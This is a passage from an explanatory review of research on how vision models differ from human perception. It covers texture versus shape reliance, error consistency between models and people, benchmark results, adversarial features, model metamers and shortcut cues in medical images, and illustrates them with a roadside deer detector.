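The loss from shuffling can be fairly compared with the loss from smoothing only if both alterations are equally severe, and Burgert and colleagues' measurements give reason to doubt this. They scored how much fine detail (texture) and contour structure (shape) each alteration left, with the original at 100%. Smoothing with a bilateral filter left 52% of the texture score, whereas six-by-six shuffling left only 18% of the shape score. The scores measure different properties, so they can't show which alteration is stronger, but a network could lose more from shuffling simply because shuffling destroys more.

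Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. Their Semantic Degradation Index measures how much harder an alteration makes it to tell categories apart, using a fixed set of image measurements instead of a neural network. They calculate it as follows:

1. A program shrinks each of 800 clean photographs, chosen in the same way as Burgert and colleagues' set, to 128 by 128 pixels. It divides the picture into 21 overlapping regions: the whole picture, its quarters and its sixteenths.
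2. In each region and colour channel, it measures the strength of patterns at different scales and orientations, using a method called wavelet decomposition.
3. It compresses this long list of measurements to at most 512 numbers per picture, then finds up to 15 combinations of them that best separate the 16 categories. It uses only the clean photographs for this step.
4. It applies exactly the same calculation to the altered photographs, so that every picture becomes a point in the same space.
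5. It compares the spread between categories with the spread within them.

If $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the point for picture $i$, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ the average of the $n_k$ pictures in category $k$, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ the average of all pictures, category separability is

$$J = \frac{\sum_k n_k \lVert \boldsymbol{\mu}_k - \boldsymbol{\mu} \rVert^2}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \lVert \mathbf{z}_i - \boldsymbol{\mu}_k \rVert^2}$$

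and the index is

$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If separability were 6 for the clean photographs and 1.5 after blurring, the index would be 0.75. An index of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before.

Jiang and colleagues then altered the photographs at many strengths and plotted each network's retained accuracy against the index. They weakened texture with Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels regardless of colour, and disrupted shape with grid distortion, which moves points on a grid and stretches the picture between them. At equal values of the index, all five CNNs tested kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. They conclude that, for these alterations, CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

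### Does matching explain the reversal?

Jiang and colleagues also report results for one typical strength of each alteration, without any matching. On average, the five CNNs kept 68.3% of their accuracy under blur and 72.3% under distortion. Four of the five lost more from blur, including ResNet-50, which kept 64.1% under blur and 72.3% under distortion. EfficientNet lost more from distortion, keeping 75.5% under blur and 72.7% under distortion. So the result had mostly reversed before the index was applied, which suggests that the new alterations explain much of the reversal.

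Both replacements, Gaussian blur and grid distortion, favour the new conclusion. Burgert and colleagues found that Gaussian blur leaves less texture than the bilateral filter (35% against 52%) but also less contour structure (66% against 80%), so some of the accuracy a network loses under blur may come from damaged shape. Grid distortion is gentler than shuffling in that it bends a deer's outline but keeps the legs attached to the body and the head at the end of the neck. ResNet-50 kept 72% under distortion in one study and 28% under six-by-six shuffling in the other.

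To check that distortion disrupts shape, Jiang and colleagues compared the edges in the original and distorted pictures and found that the match fell almost to zero. But their paper also shows that such measures fall sharply when a picture shifts sideways by five pixels, which leaves the object's shape intact. The check therefore shows that edges have moved, but it provides little information about how much usable shape remains.

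One weakness of the index is that its 15 combinations are fitted to the same 800 clean photographs that supply the baseline, with only 50 photographs per category and up to 512 numbers to choose from. The combinations can therefore separate the clean photographs partly through accidental details. Any alteration destroys those details, and blur and distortion may do so at different rates, which would skew the matching. Fitting the combinations on a separate set of photographs would reduce this problem. Jiang and colleagues found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separability, and they state that their conclusions depend on the alterations, models, photographs and measurements they used.

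The criticism of the older comparison is still sound. A loss of 72% from shuffling and 20% from smoothing doesn't prove that shape matters more, because nobody knows whether the two alterations removed equal amounts of useful information. But replacing both alterations with others doesn't establish the opposite ranking. A fairer test would put shuffling, distortion, blur and bilateral filtering on the same scale and measure how well people recognise each set of pictures.

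The comparison between kinds of network is more reliable, because all of them were tested on the same altered pictures. Five transformers kept 83.6% of their accuracy under blur and 84.2% under distortion, much more than the CNNs did. Jiang and colleagues also used the models' features to predict brain activity that scanners had recorded while eight people looked at photographs. Altering the pictures worsened the predictions more for CNNs than for transformers. However, the people had seen only the original photographs, so this result shows that the transformers' features are more stable, but not how a human brain responds to a blurred or distorted picture.

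### Is the bias built into convolution?

Kayyam (2026) defends the older view in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. He argues that CNNs favour texture because their filters cover small neighbourhoods and the steps that shrink each layer's output discard the exact positions of parts. On this view, more data and better training can change a network's behaviour, but the preference for texture will return when conditions change.

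Kayyam's experiment used pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. Each contained either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, at a random size and position. In the 5,000 training pictures, shape and texture always went together, so a network could solve the task with either. He tested the networks on four kinds of picture: the same combinations, swapped combinations, texture without a shape, and shape without its texture. He trained every network from scratch ten times.

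All the networks did almost perfectly on the familiar combinations. Their accuracy fell sharply when the textures were swapped, because they relied on texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict test and the suppression test agreed. This is evidence that the two methods needn't contradict each other when they use the same pictures and networks.

The experiment gives less support to the claim about architecture. Kayyam also tested two networks without convolution, a transformer and a simple multilayer perceptron, and these too did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. The task may make texture easier to learn, because stripes and dots are visible in any small part of the figure, whereas a small square and a small circle differ by a few pixels at the corners.

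To isolate the effect of architecture, Kayyam left out the image alterations that modern training uses, so his experiment can't show that training is unable to remove the preference. The two ResNet-50s in Burgert and colleagues' test show how much training can change, although the better one may only have learned to tolerate shuffled pictures. Kayyam also found that a CNN in which only the strongest responses stay active relied less on texture, but this improvement disappeared on textured versions of two other small-image collections.

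*Position* raises a stronger objection to Burgert and colleagues in its abstract. A network that depends on local contours may recognise a hoof or an ear without representing the whole animal, so its reliance on local shape doesn't show that it sees shape as people do. Testing whether it does requires pictures in which only the arrangement of the parts changes.

### The same pieces in a different arrangement

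Doshi and colleagues built such pictures, which they call visual anagrams, including the wolf and elephant described earlier. They used a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps guided by a text prompt. At each step, the program calculated one correction that made the picture look more like a wolf and another that made a rearranged copy look more like an elephant. It then put the pieces of the second correction back in the original order and added the two corrections together.

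The test has 72 pairs covering nine animals. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it names both animals correctly. Random guessing would succeed in $1/9 \times 1/9$ of cases, or about 1.2%.

The basic ResNet-50 solved 12 pairs, even fewer than the 17 solved by the label-trained transformer described earlier. DINOv2 solved 44 and SigLIP solved 56. The best models did nearly as well as the people Doshi and colleagues tested, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds. BagNets solved one to four pairs. Their small windows cover the joins between squares, so their failure suggests that the joins don't reveal the answer.

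The original test used only 72 pairs, but Doshi and colleagues later repeated it with 1,440, and the 86 models' scores on the two tests correlated at 0.99. The pictures look like paintings on a grey background, so a low score may partly reflect a style unfamiliar to the model.

Training on Stylized-ImageNet, adversarial training and keeping only the strongest responses in each layer all raise a network's shape bias, but they hardly changed its anagram score. The higher shape bias may again come only from weaker use of texture. Across the models, the anagram score also correlated more strongly than shape bias with accuracy on noisy pictures (0.81 against 0.62) and with a tendency to rely on the object instead of the background (0.76 against 0.32). The models also differ in size and training data, so these correlations don't show that better use of arrangement improves the other abilities.

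The results also bear on Kayyam's claim. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that both CNNs and transformers did badly after ordinary training on labels. The label-trained transformer and the SigLIP model are in the same size class and use the same patch size, so the difference in their scores probably comes mostly from training. Architecture may still limit what training can achieve, since all the highest scorers were transformers. The 86 models included no CNN trained with captions, so the test can't show whether one would score as high.

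### A judgement on the texture dispute

The claim that CNNs are biased towards texture combines several claims. CNNs with ordinary ImageNet training tend to classify the original cue-conflict pictures by texture, though they do so much less when the texture doesn't fill the background. It is still unclear whether they also need texture more than shape in ordinary photographs. The answer depends on how the photographs are altered, and neither Burgert and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues have shown that their method is the right one.

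The disagreement may be partly about terminology. Shuffling small squares breaks short contours, and Gaussian blur weakens both short contours and fur. A network that depends on either kind of fine detail would do much worse in both tests, and one team would attribute the drop to local shape while the other attributed it to texture. This explanation also fits the anagram results, where the older networks did poorly although every local detail was present. The best-supported conclusion is that older CNNs depend more than people do on small-scale detail and make less use of how parts fit together.

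The evidence doesn't support the claim that convolution makes this problem unavoidable, but recent or compact models can still have it, as MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet do. An operator therefore has to test the particular model, preferably on images from the place where it will be used.

### Testing a model on one's own images

For the road authority's deer detector, a useful test needs a few hundred labelled pictures and a few volunteers.

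1. Collect pictures from the authority's own cameras, with and without deer, from different seasons and times of day. Don't keep only those that the model finds easy. With 400 pictures and an accuracy of 80%, chance alone can shift the result by about 4 percentage points either way.
2. Check how much texture the pictures contain. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compare the brightness pattern of each picture with a copy in which a filter has flattened the fine detail. If the two are nearly identical, as they might be for dark or foggy scenes, there is little texture to remove, and a small loss from smoothing means little.
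3. Make altered copies at several strengths, using at least two methods for each cue. Include grid lines without shuffling as a control. Shuffle only the area around the animal, and an area of the same size in empty scenes, because shuffling the whole picture would scatter the deer across the road.
4. Ask several people to label the altered pictures, showing each person only one version of each. This establishes the human-tolerated range, the amount of change that leaves people's recognition unaffected.
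5. Run the model at the decision threshold it will use on the road, and count missed deer and false alarms separately. When comparing tasks with different numbers of classes, correct for guessing, as Burgert and colleagues do:

$$\text{corrected retained accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

If half the pictures contain deer and removing a cue cuts the model's accuracy from 95% to 50%, the model keeps 53% of its original accuracy. Corrected for chance, however, it keeps none, because random guessing would also be right 50% of the time.

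The authority should mainly use the results to compare models on the same altered pictures, because that comparison works even if some alterations are more severe than others. It should rank the cues for a single model only if the order stays the same across different methods and strengths of alteration. The most important losses are those caused by alterations that people can tolerate, since staff looking at the same pictures would see nothing wrong. If mild blur makes the model miss deer that volunteers still recognise easily, the authority should next collect real pictures taken through a dirty or badly focused lens and test the model on those.

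## Comparing a model's mistakes with people's

Suppression tests and visual anagrams show how many pictures a model gets wrong, but not whether a person would get the same ones wrong. Suppose the road authority's deer detector and a control-room worker each misjudge 10 of the same 100 pictures. If the detector's errors are all deer behind a wire fence and the worker's are all deer in near-darkness, the worker can correct every error the detector makes. If both misjudge the same ten dark pictures, the worker can't correct any of them, and the authority is paying for a backup that doesn't work. Both observers are 90% accurate in either case, so measuring the overlap in their errors requires a separate statistic.

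### Error consistency

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced the standard measure, error consistency. Two observers, people or models, label the same pictures. For each picture, the researchers note only whether each observer was right. The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the share of pictures on which both were right or both were wrong.

Accurate observers agree often by chance alone. If each is right 95% of the time, they agree on at least 90% of the pictures even if they never fail on the same one. For observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ whose errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

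$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the largest amount by which agreement could exceed chance. Statisticians call this Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A kappa of 1 means that the observers fail on exactly the same pictures, 0 means that their errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and a negative value means that their errors overlap less than chance predicts.

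If one observer is right 90% of the time and another 80%, they should agree by chance on $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$, or 74% of the pictures. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is $0.06 / 0.26$, or about 0.23. Out of 1,000 pictures, they would both get the same 50 wrong, compared with 20 by chance.

These two observers cannot reach a kappa of 1, because one makes twice as many errors as the other. Even if the better observer failed only on pictures that the other also got wrong, they would agree on 90% of the pictures and kappa would be 0.62. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) therefore warn against comparing kappas without looking at the accuracies. They also prove that kappa is 0 whenever exactly one observer makes no errors.

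Kappa also ignores what the wrong answers were. If a person calls a bear a dog and a model calls it a cat, the formula counts this as agreement because both are wrong, even though comparing the answers would reveal an error. When the only possible answers are "deer" and "no deer", two wrong answers are always identical, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

### Networks share errors with one another

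In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to 16 CNNs trained on ImageNet and to the ten people who had taken the original cue-conflict test. On the cue-conflict pictures, people's average kappa with one another was 0.331. ResNet-50's average with people was 0.068, and the much older AlexNet's was 0.080. CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the visual areas of the primate brain, scored 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50, so its errors were very similar to those of an ordinary CNN.

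Unequal accuracy explains part of the gap between people and CNNs. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the CNNs 54%, which limits kappa between a typical person and a typical CNN to about 0.56. But the CNNs' errors overlapped with each other more than people's errors did, on silhouettes, edge drawings and cue-conflict pictures.

A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) published a much larger comparison, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, which tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures. Five sets were sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict pictures and photographs repainted in the style of a painting. The other 12 contained photographs changed by, for example, adding noise, lowering the contrast, blurring or rotating them. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, giving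 85,120 answers.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy on altered pictures | Average kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ViT-L, a large transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student, a CNN | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

ViT-L and Noisy Student were both more accurate than people overall, Noisy Student by a wide margin. Yet Noisy Student's errors resembled people's less than ResNet-50's did, even though ResNet-50 made more than twice as many errors. More accurate models made more human-like errors, as measured by kappa, on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict pictures and blurred images, but not on the other 12 sets, which included noise, low contrast and rotation.

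A second network may be a poor backup if it was trained on the same photographs as the first. In the same study, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different architectures but learned from the same photographs, had kappas between 0.56 and 0.74 on the five sets without graded distortions. When Geirhos and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a copy trained on Stylized-ImageNet, kappa was lower on all five. It fell to 0.09 on the repainted photographs and 0.10 on edge drawings, but only to 0.67 on silhouettes. The researchers suggest that networks trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts. If so, detectors from two suppliers may miss the same deer because both suppliers used the same public photographs, even if one sells a CNN and the other a transformer.

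### How precise the measure is

Studies often report kappa as a single number, although a few pictures can change it noticeably. Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. A program randomly draws a new list of the same length from the recorded pairs of answers, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. In their simulations, an interval based on 400 pictures was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines in the 2021 study.

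Averaging over 17 sets of pictures makes the 2021 results more precise than that. When Klein and colleagues resampled those data, people were still more consistent with one another than models were with people, but every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours' in the ranking. The ranking was fairly stable overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 between the original order and the resampled ones. A buyer can therefore take the difference between people and models seriously, but a kappa that is 0.02 higher isn't a good reason to choose one model over another. This analysis uses the 2021 models' answers, so it doesn't show how newer models behave. For those, the best available evidence on whether their errors match people's is the comparison of 69 depth-estimation networks described earlier, which covers a different task.

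Klein and colleagues also explain what a kappa value means. For two equally accurate observers, a kappa of 0.23 is what would result if one copied the other's answer on 23% of the pictures and answered independently on the rest. This interpretation also holds for unequal accuracies if the person whose answers the model supposedly copies is right on exactly half the pictures. As a practical compromise, they recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, and never above 90%, because an observer who is rarely wrong makes too few errors to compare.

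### Simple visual tasks for vision-language models

Some newer tests use puzzles that people find easy. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions of 22 kinds that need little language or knowledge, such as following a line through a tangle, finding two identical figures or counting stacked blocks when some are hidden. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. Of the vision-language models tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, all with the highest reasoning effort available.

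The comparison with children is rougher because it used only 20 of the questions and 20 children in each of four age groups, all from one school. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds.

A person would have trouble guessing which tasks the models fail.

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
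|---|---|---|---|
| Logic patterns | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Observing lines | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| Connecting lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Counting 3D blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Finding the different figure | 87.5% | 56.3% | 9.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was much better than GPT-5.2 at one task with lines and much worse at the other. In one puzzle, three winding lines connect pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini described each line's path in words ("curves down", "goes up to green") but switched lines at a crossing, so it swapped two of its three answers.

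Chen and colleagues think the models make such errors because they turn shapes into verbal descriptions and lose the exact geometry. The models' written reasoning fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers also gave 280 adapted questions to models that answer by drawing on the picture. The best model solved 18.3% of them, and no model solved any of the mazes or line-connecting puzzles. These models differ from the others and were scored by another method, but their results suggest that avoiding words doesn't solve the problem by itself.

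These scores are all from January 2026, and the best have since risen. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, listed Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI at 68.5%, still about 26 points below the adults. Moonshot AI reported that figure itself, and LLM Stats listed no independently verified result for any of the four models in its table. Moonshot AI staff also helped write the benchmark. Because the questions are public, developers can train models on similar puzzles, which may raise scores without much improving performance on other simple visual tasks.

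BabyVision compares models' and people's scores, not their errors on individual pictures. Adults scored 94%, so there would be few human errors to match with a model's. The result is still useful to an operator because it shows that a model can fail at something a person does without effort. For example, the road authority should test a vision-language model on tangled cables before using it to check which cable leads to which camera, even if the model explains complicated diagrams well.

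### Do models and people see the same textures as similar?

A model and a person might both use texture but disagree about which textures look alike. Much of the research on shape and texture instead treats texture as a single cue that a model uses to a greater or lesser extent. To study such disagreements, de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, used 5,640 photographs of textures in 47 categories, such as "braided". Three programs produced synthetic versions of each photograph. One version kept the colours and most of the local structure, another was grey and kept less detail, and the simplest consisted of black and white squares.

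Fifty-one people saw three round grey patches for 200 milliseconds and had to pick the odd one out. Two patches were of the same type, such as photographs, and the third was of another. People could usually tell the black and white squares from the other types, but they often confused the photographs with the two more detailed synthetic versions.

For the models, the researchers used each model's features to find each texture's nearest neighbour among the photographs. They then checked how close the synthetic versions of those two textures were to each other, and repeated the comparison in the opposite direction. If textures that are close in one type are also close in the other, the model represents the two types similarly. The researchers calculated this similarity for each of the six pairings of texture types and compared it with people's accuracy on the same pairing. The correlation was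 0.96 for CLIP, 0.96 for DINOv2 and 0.94 for iGPT, all transformers. For VGG-19, the only CNN tested, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant ($p = 0.150$).

With only six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant, so the result for VGG-19 doesn't show that its features are unrelated to human perception. De Paolis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to architecture. They describe all four models as trained on ImageNet, but CLIP learned from 400 million images with text, so training is another possible cause. The calculation may also have favoured the transformers. The researchers averaged the transformers' features over all positions but mention no such averaging for VGG-19. The strands in a synthetic braid are in different places from those in the original, and averaging would hide that difference. The study is a good reason to test more CNNs, but it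 can't settle whether transformers in general perceive texture as people do. It also measured similarity, and a model that groups textures as people do may still make different mistakes.

### Pairing a model with a human reviewer

When a model and its reviewer make different mistakes, the reviewer is more useful but the model is harder to predict. The earlier worked example shows that both effects depend on how much their errors overlap. Suppose the observer with 90% accuracy is the deer detector, and the one with 80% is a reviewer who independently labels the same 1,000 difficult pictures. The detector makes 100 errors and the reviewer 200.

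| Kappa | Detector errors that the reviewer gets right | Detector's error rate where the reviewer is wrong | Detector's error rate where the reviewer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.23 | 50 | 25% | 6% |
| 0 | 80 | 10% | 10% |

At a kappa of 0, the reviewer gets 80 of the detector's 100 errors right. But the detector fails just as often on pictures the reviewer gets right as on those the reviewer gets wrong, so the reviewer's own experience doesn't help predict where it will fail. At 0.62, the detector fails only where the reviewer fails too, so the reviewer could warn the authority about the dangerous conditions but couldn't correct any of the detector's errors. People can find a picture difficult and still get it right, so their sense of difficulty may be somewhat more informative than their errors alone.

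A low kappa helps the authority only if disagreements lead to a better check, such as a longer look or another picture taken a second later. If the reviewer's answer always replaces the detector's, the final accuracy is the reviewer's 80%, which is worse than using the detector alone. If the better check were always right, a kappa of 0.23 would leave 50 errors after 200 checks, and a kappa of 0 would leave 20 errors after 260 checks. None of this applies to deer the detector misses if the reviewer sees only the pictures that triggered an alert.

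Published kappas are a poor substitute for comparing the detector's mistakes with people's on the authority's own pictures. In the laboratory, people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, whereas a reviewer may have ten seconds and can zoom in. Volunteers in the authority's test should have as much time as the reviewer will have at work. If the detector is right on 95% of ordinary pictures, it will make only about 50 errors on 1,000 of them, so the test needs more pictures taken in fog, at dusk and in heavy rain.

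How the authority selects those pictures also matters. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an example in which researchers cropped or blurred photographs until most people no longer recognised the object. At that point, a tiny further reduction lowered the recognition rate by 0.71 on average for people but by only 0.14 for computer-vision programs. When other researchers let a neural network select the crops, the network showed a fairly large drop and people a small one, so the first result does not by itself establish a basic difference between people and machines. If the authority collects only pictures that its staff find hard, it will miss many that are hard only for the detector. It should choose pictures by place, time and weather, before anyone knows whether staff or the detector get them wrong.

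## Finding cues that people cannot see or do not use

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a cue such as shape, texture or colour only if they have thought of that cue. A network may also use patterns that nobody would think to test, because people cannot see them or have no use for them. Some evidence for such patterns comes from adversarial images, the pictures with tiny misleading changes that adversarial training uses. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these changes alter patterns that carry real information about what a picture shows. Many researchers had previously treated the resulting errors as statistical flukes.

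### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues gave every photograph in a training collection a new label at random, then adjusted its pixels very slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that label. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat", although a person would still see only a dog. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The new network did better than guessing, even though the visible content of its training pictures had nothing to do with their labels, so the adjustments must have contained cues that also help classify ordinary photographs.

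In a stricter version, the new labels followed a fixed rule. If the rule labels every dog a "cat", a network that learns from visible content such as shape or fur will call real dogs cats, which lowers its score.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adjusted photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
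| Adjusted photographs, labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The networks did far better, even when the visible content pointed to the wrong class. They must have learned patterns that people couldn't see in the training pictures and that also occur in ordinary photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns useful but non-robust features. In their definition, a feature is a function $f$ that assigns a number to each image $x$, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

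$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is also robust if it still agrees with the label after the most harmful small change $\delta$ that the rules allow:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. As with other cues, the ordinary training loss does not favor the robust kind.

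The researchers also built training pictures that mainly contained the features used by an adversarially trained network. A new network that received only ordinary training on these pictures was accurate and fairly resistant to small changes in its input. The vulnerability therefore comes partly from the training pictures, not only from the training method.

Some objections concern how much the experiment proves. In a response to the paper, Gabriel Goh found that the random-label pictures contain a small amount of visible information about the new label. This can't explain the result for the fixed rule, where the visible information is misleading. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images from which a network learns nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that non-robust features are not the only cause of adversarial errors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*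 (2025) proposes that these errors also arise because networks store more features than they have separate units for. Some of the patterns are also at least partly visible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would choose for adversarial images and did better than chance on most of them.

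These objections do not overturn the main finding that a network can reach high accuracy using patterns its users cannot see. Different networks also tend to learn the same patterns. Adversarial images made for one network often mislead others, and Ilyas and colleagues found that this happened most with architectures that had learned well from the adjusted pictures. This overlap is a further reason not to rely on a second supplier's detector as a backup.

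### Pictures that only the model recognises

Networks also ignore differences that people find obvious. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, demonstrated this with pictures they call model metamers. In research on colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical to people. A model metamer is a picture that produces nearly the same response in a network as a particular photograph, although its pixels may be completely different. To make one, a program does the following:

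1. It runs a photograph through the network and records the response at one chosen stage.
2. It runs a picture of random noise through the same network and compares the two responses.
3. It adjusts the noise picture's pixels to reduce the difference, leaving the network's weights unchanged, and repeats this until the responses match.

Each stage of the network uses only the output of earlier stages, so a metamer that matches a photograph at one stage also matches it at all later stages, including the final answer. The researchers kept a metamer only if it matched the photograph much more closely than random pairs of pictures match each other, and if the network gave the metamer and the photograph the same label.

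Researchers made metamers for ten vision networks, five of them trained on datasets larger than ImageNet, and asked people to assign each picture to one of 16 categories. Metamers from early stages usually resembled the original photograph, but people's accuracy fell at later stages and was close to chance, about 6%, for the last ones. Many of those pictures looked like noise. The results were similar for networks trained without labels.

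Changes to training or architecture made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still found every network's late-stage metamers much harder to recognise than ordinary photographs. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, and people did better on a network's metamers when other networks did. This suggests that part of what a network ignores is specific to that network, whereas networks often share the patterns behind adversarial images. A network's resistance to adversarial images also poorly predicted whether people could recognise its metamers, so operators can't assume that a model made resistant to small image changes interprets images as people do.

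The experiment shows that a picture can score very high for "deer" without containing anything a person would recognise as one. It doesn't indicate how often a deer detector will fail, because a roadside camera will almost never produce a metamer by accident.

### Blurred mammograms

Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, looked for unused cues in the real task of detecting cancer in mammograms (breast X-rays). Ten radiologists each read the same 720 screening exams once. For each reading, the researchers randomly picked one of nine levels of blur, from none to severe. Five copies of a network, trained from different random starting weights, read every exam at all nine levels.

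The researchers used Gaussian blur and expressed its strength as a length on the breast, from 0.17 to 4 millimetres. They analysed microcalcifications and soft-tissue lesions separately. Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks, and radiologists often have to zoom in to see them. Soft-tissue lesions, such as masses, cover larger areas.

Each radiologist had seen only one ninth of the possible combinations of exam and blur. To estimate the rest, Makino and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the probability that reader $r$ calls breast $n$ malignant at blur level $s$ is

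$$p = \sigma\left(b_g + \mu_n + \gamma_{s,g} + \nu_{r,g}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the kind of lesion, $b_g$ is how readily readers report that kind, $\mu_n$ is how suspicious this breast looks, and $\nu_{r,g}$ is the reader's own tendency to call such lesions malignant. The function $\sigma$ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The term of interest, $\gamma_{s,g}$, is the effect of the blur after accounting for the other terms. A negative value means blur makes readers less confident that they are looking at cancer. The researchers also measured how far apart the predictions for malignant and non-malignant breasts were, since a reader can lose confidence and still tell the two apart.

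For microcalcifications, blur reduced confidence and separation in both radiologists and networks, so the test couldn't show whether they use different features. For soft-tissue lesions, blur reduced both measures in the networks but had almost no effect on radiologists. When the researchers pooled the two kinds of lesion, radiologists and networks appeared about equally sensitive to blur. A hospital that tests a product on cancers without separating lesion types could also miss this difference.

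Blur too mild to see does not explain the radiologists' results. Earlier work had found that radiologists notice simulated blur from about 0.4 millimetres of movement, and the conclusions remained the same without the three blur levels below that threshold. The radiologists could therefore see that the images had changed, but they didn't need the missing detail to judge soft-tissue lesions.

Another possibility is that the networks did badly only because they had not been trained on blurred images. Makino and colleagues therefore trained new networks on blurred mammograms and tested them on equally blurred ones. For soft-tissue lesions, these networks separated malignant from non-malignant breasts about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images. For microcalcifications, retraining helped only a little. So the original networks relied on fine detail in soft tissue even though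 the task could be done without it, but the fine detail in microcalcifications contained information they needed.

Seven radiologists also marked up to three suspicious regions per image in 120 of the exams. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring everything outside these regions reduced the original networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image, while blurring only the inside reduced it less. Part of this difference may be because the marked boxes cover much less area than the rest of the breast.

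The study included only 30 malignant soft-tissue cases, and all the mammograms came from one hospital system. The results held for two quite different network designs, but neither is recent. The study also did not establish what the networks had found. The fine detail might be a sign of disease that radiologists overlook, or it might reflect how the images were made, and a new mammography machine could change it even if the images still looked acceptable to radiologists.

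### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Researchers have identified some of the cues that networks pick up in chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

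The researchers report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia receives a higher score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A CNN trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached 0.931 on new X-rays from both places, but only 0.815 in Indiana. It reached 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone. The combined figure is higher than either because the network could rank Mount Sinai patients, who had pneumonia more often, above NIH patients. A program that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861.

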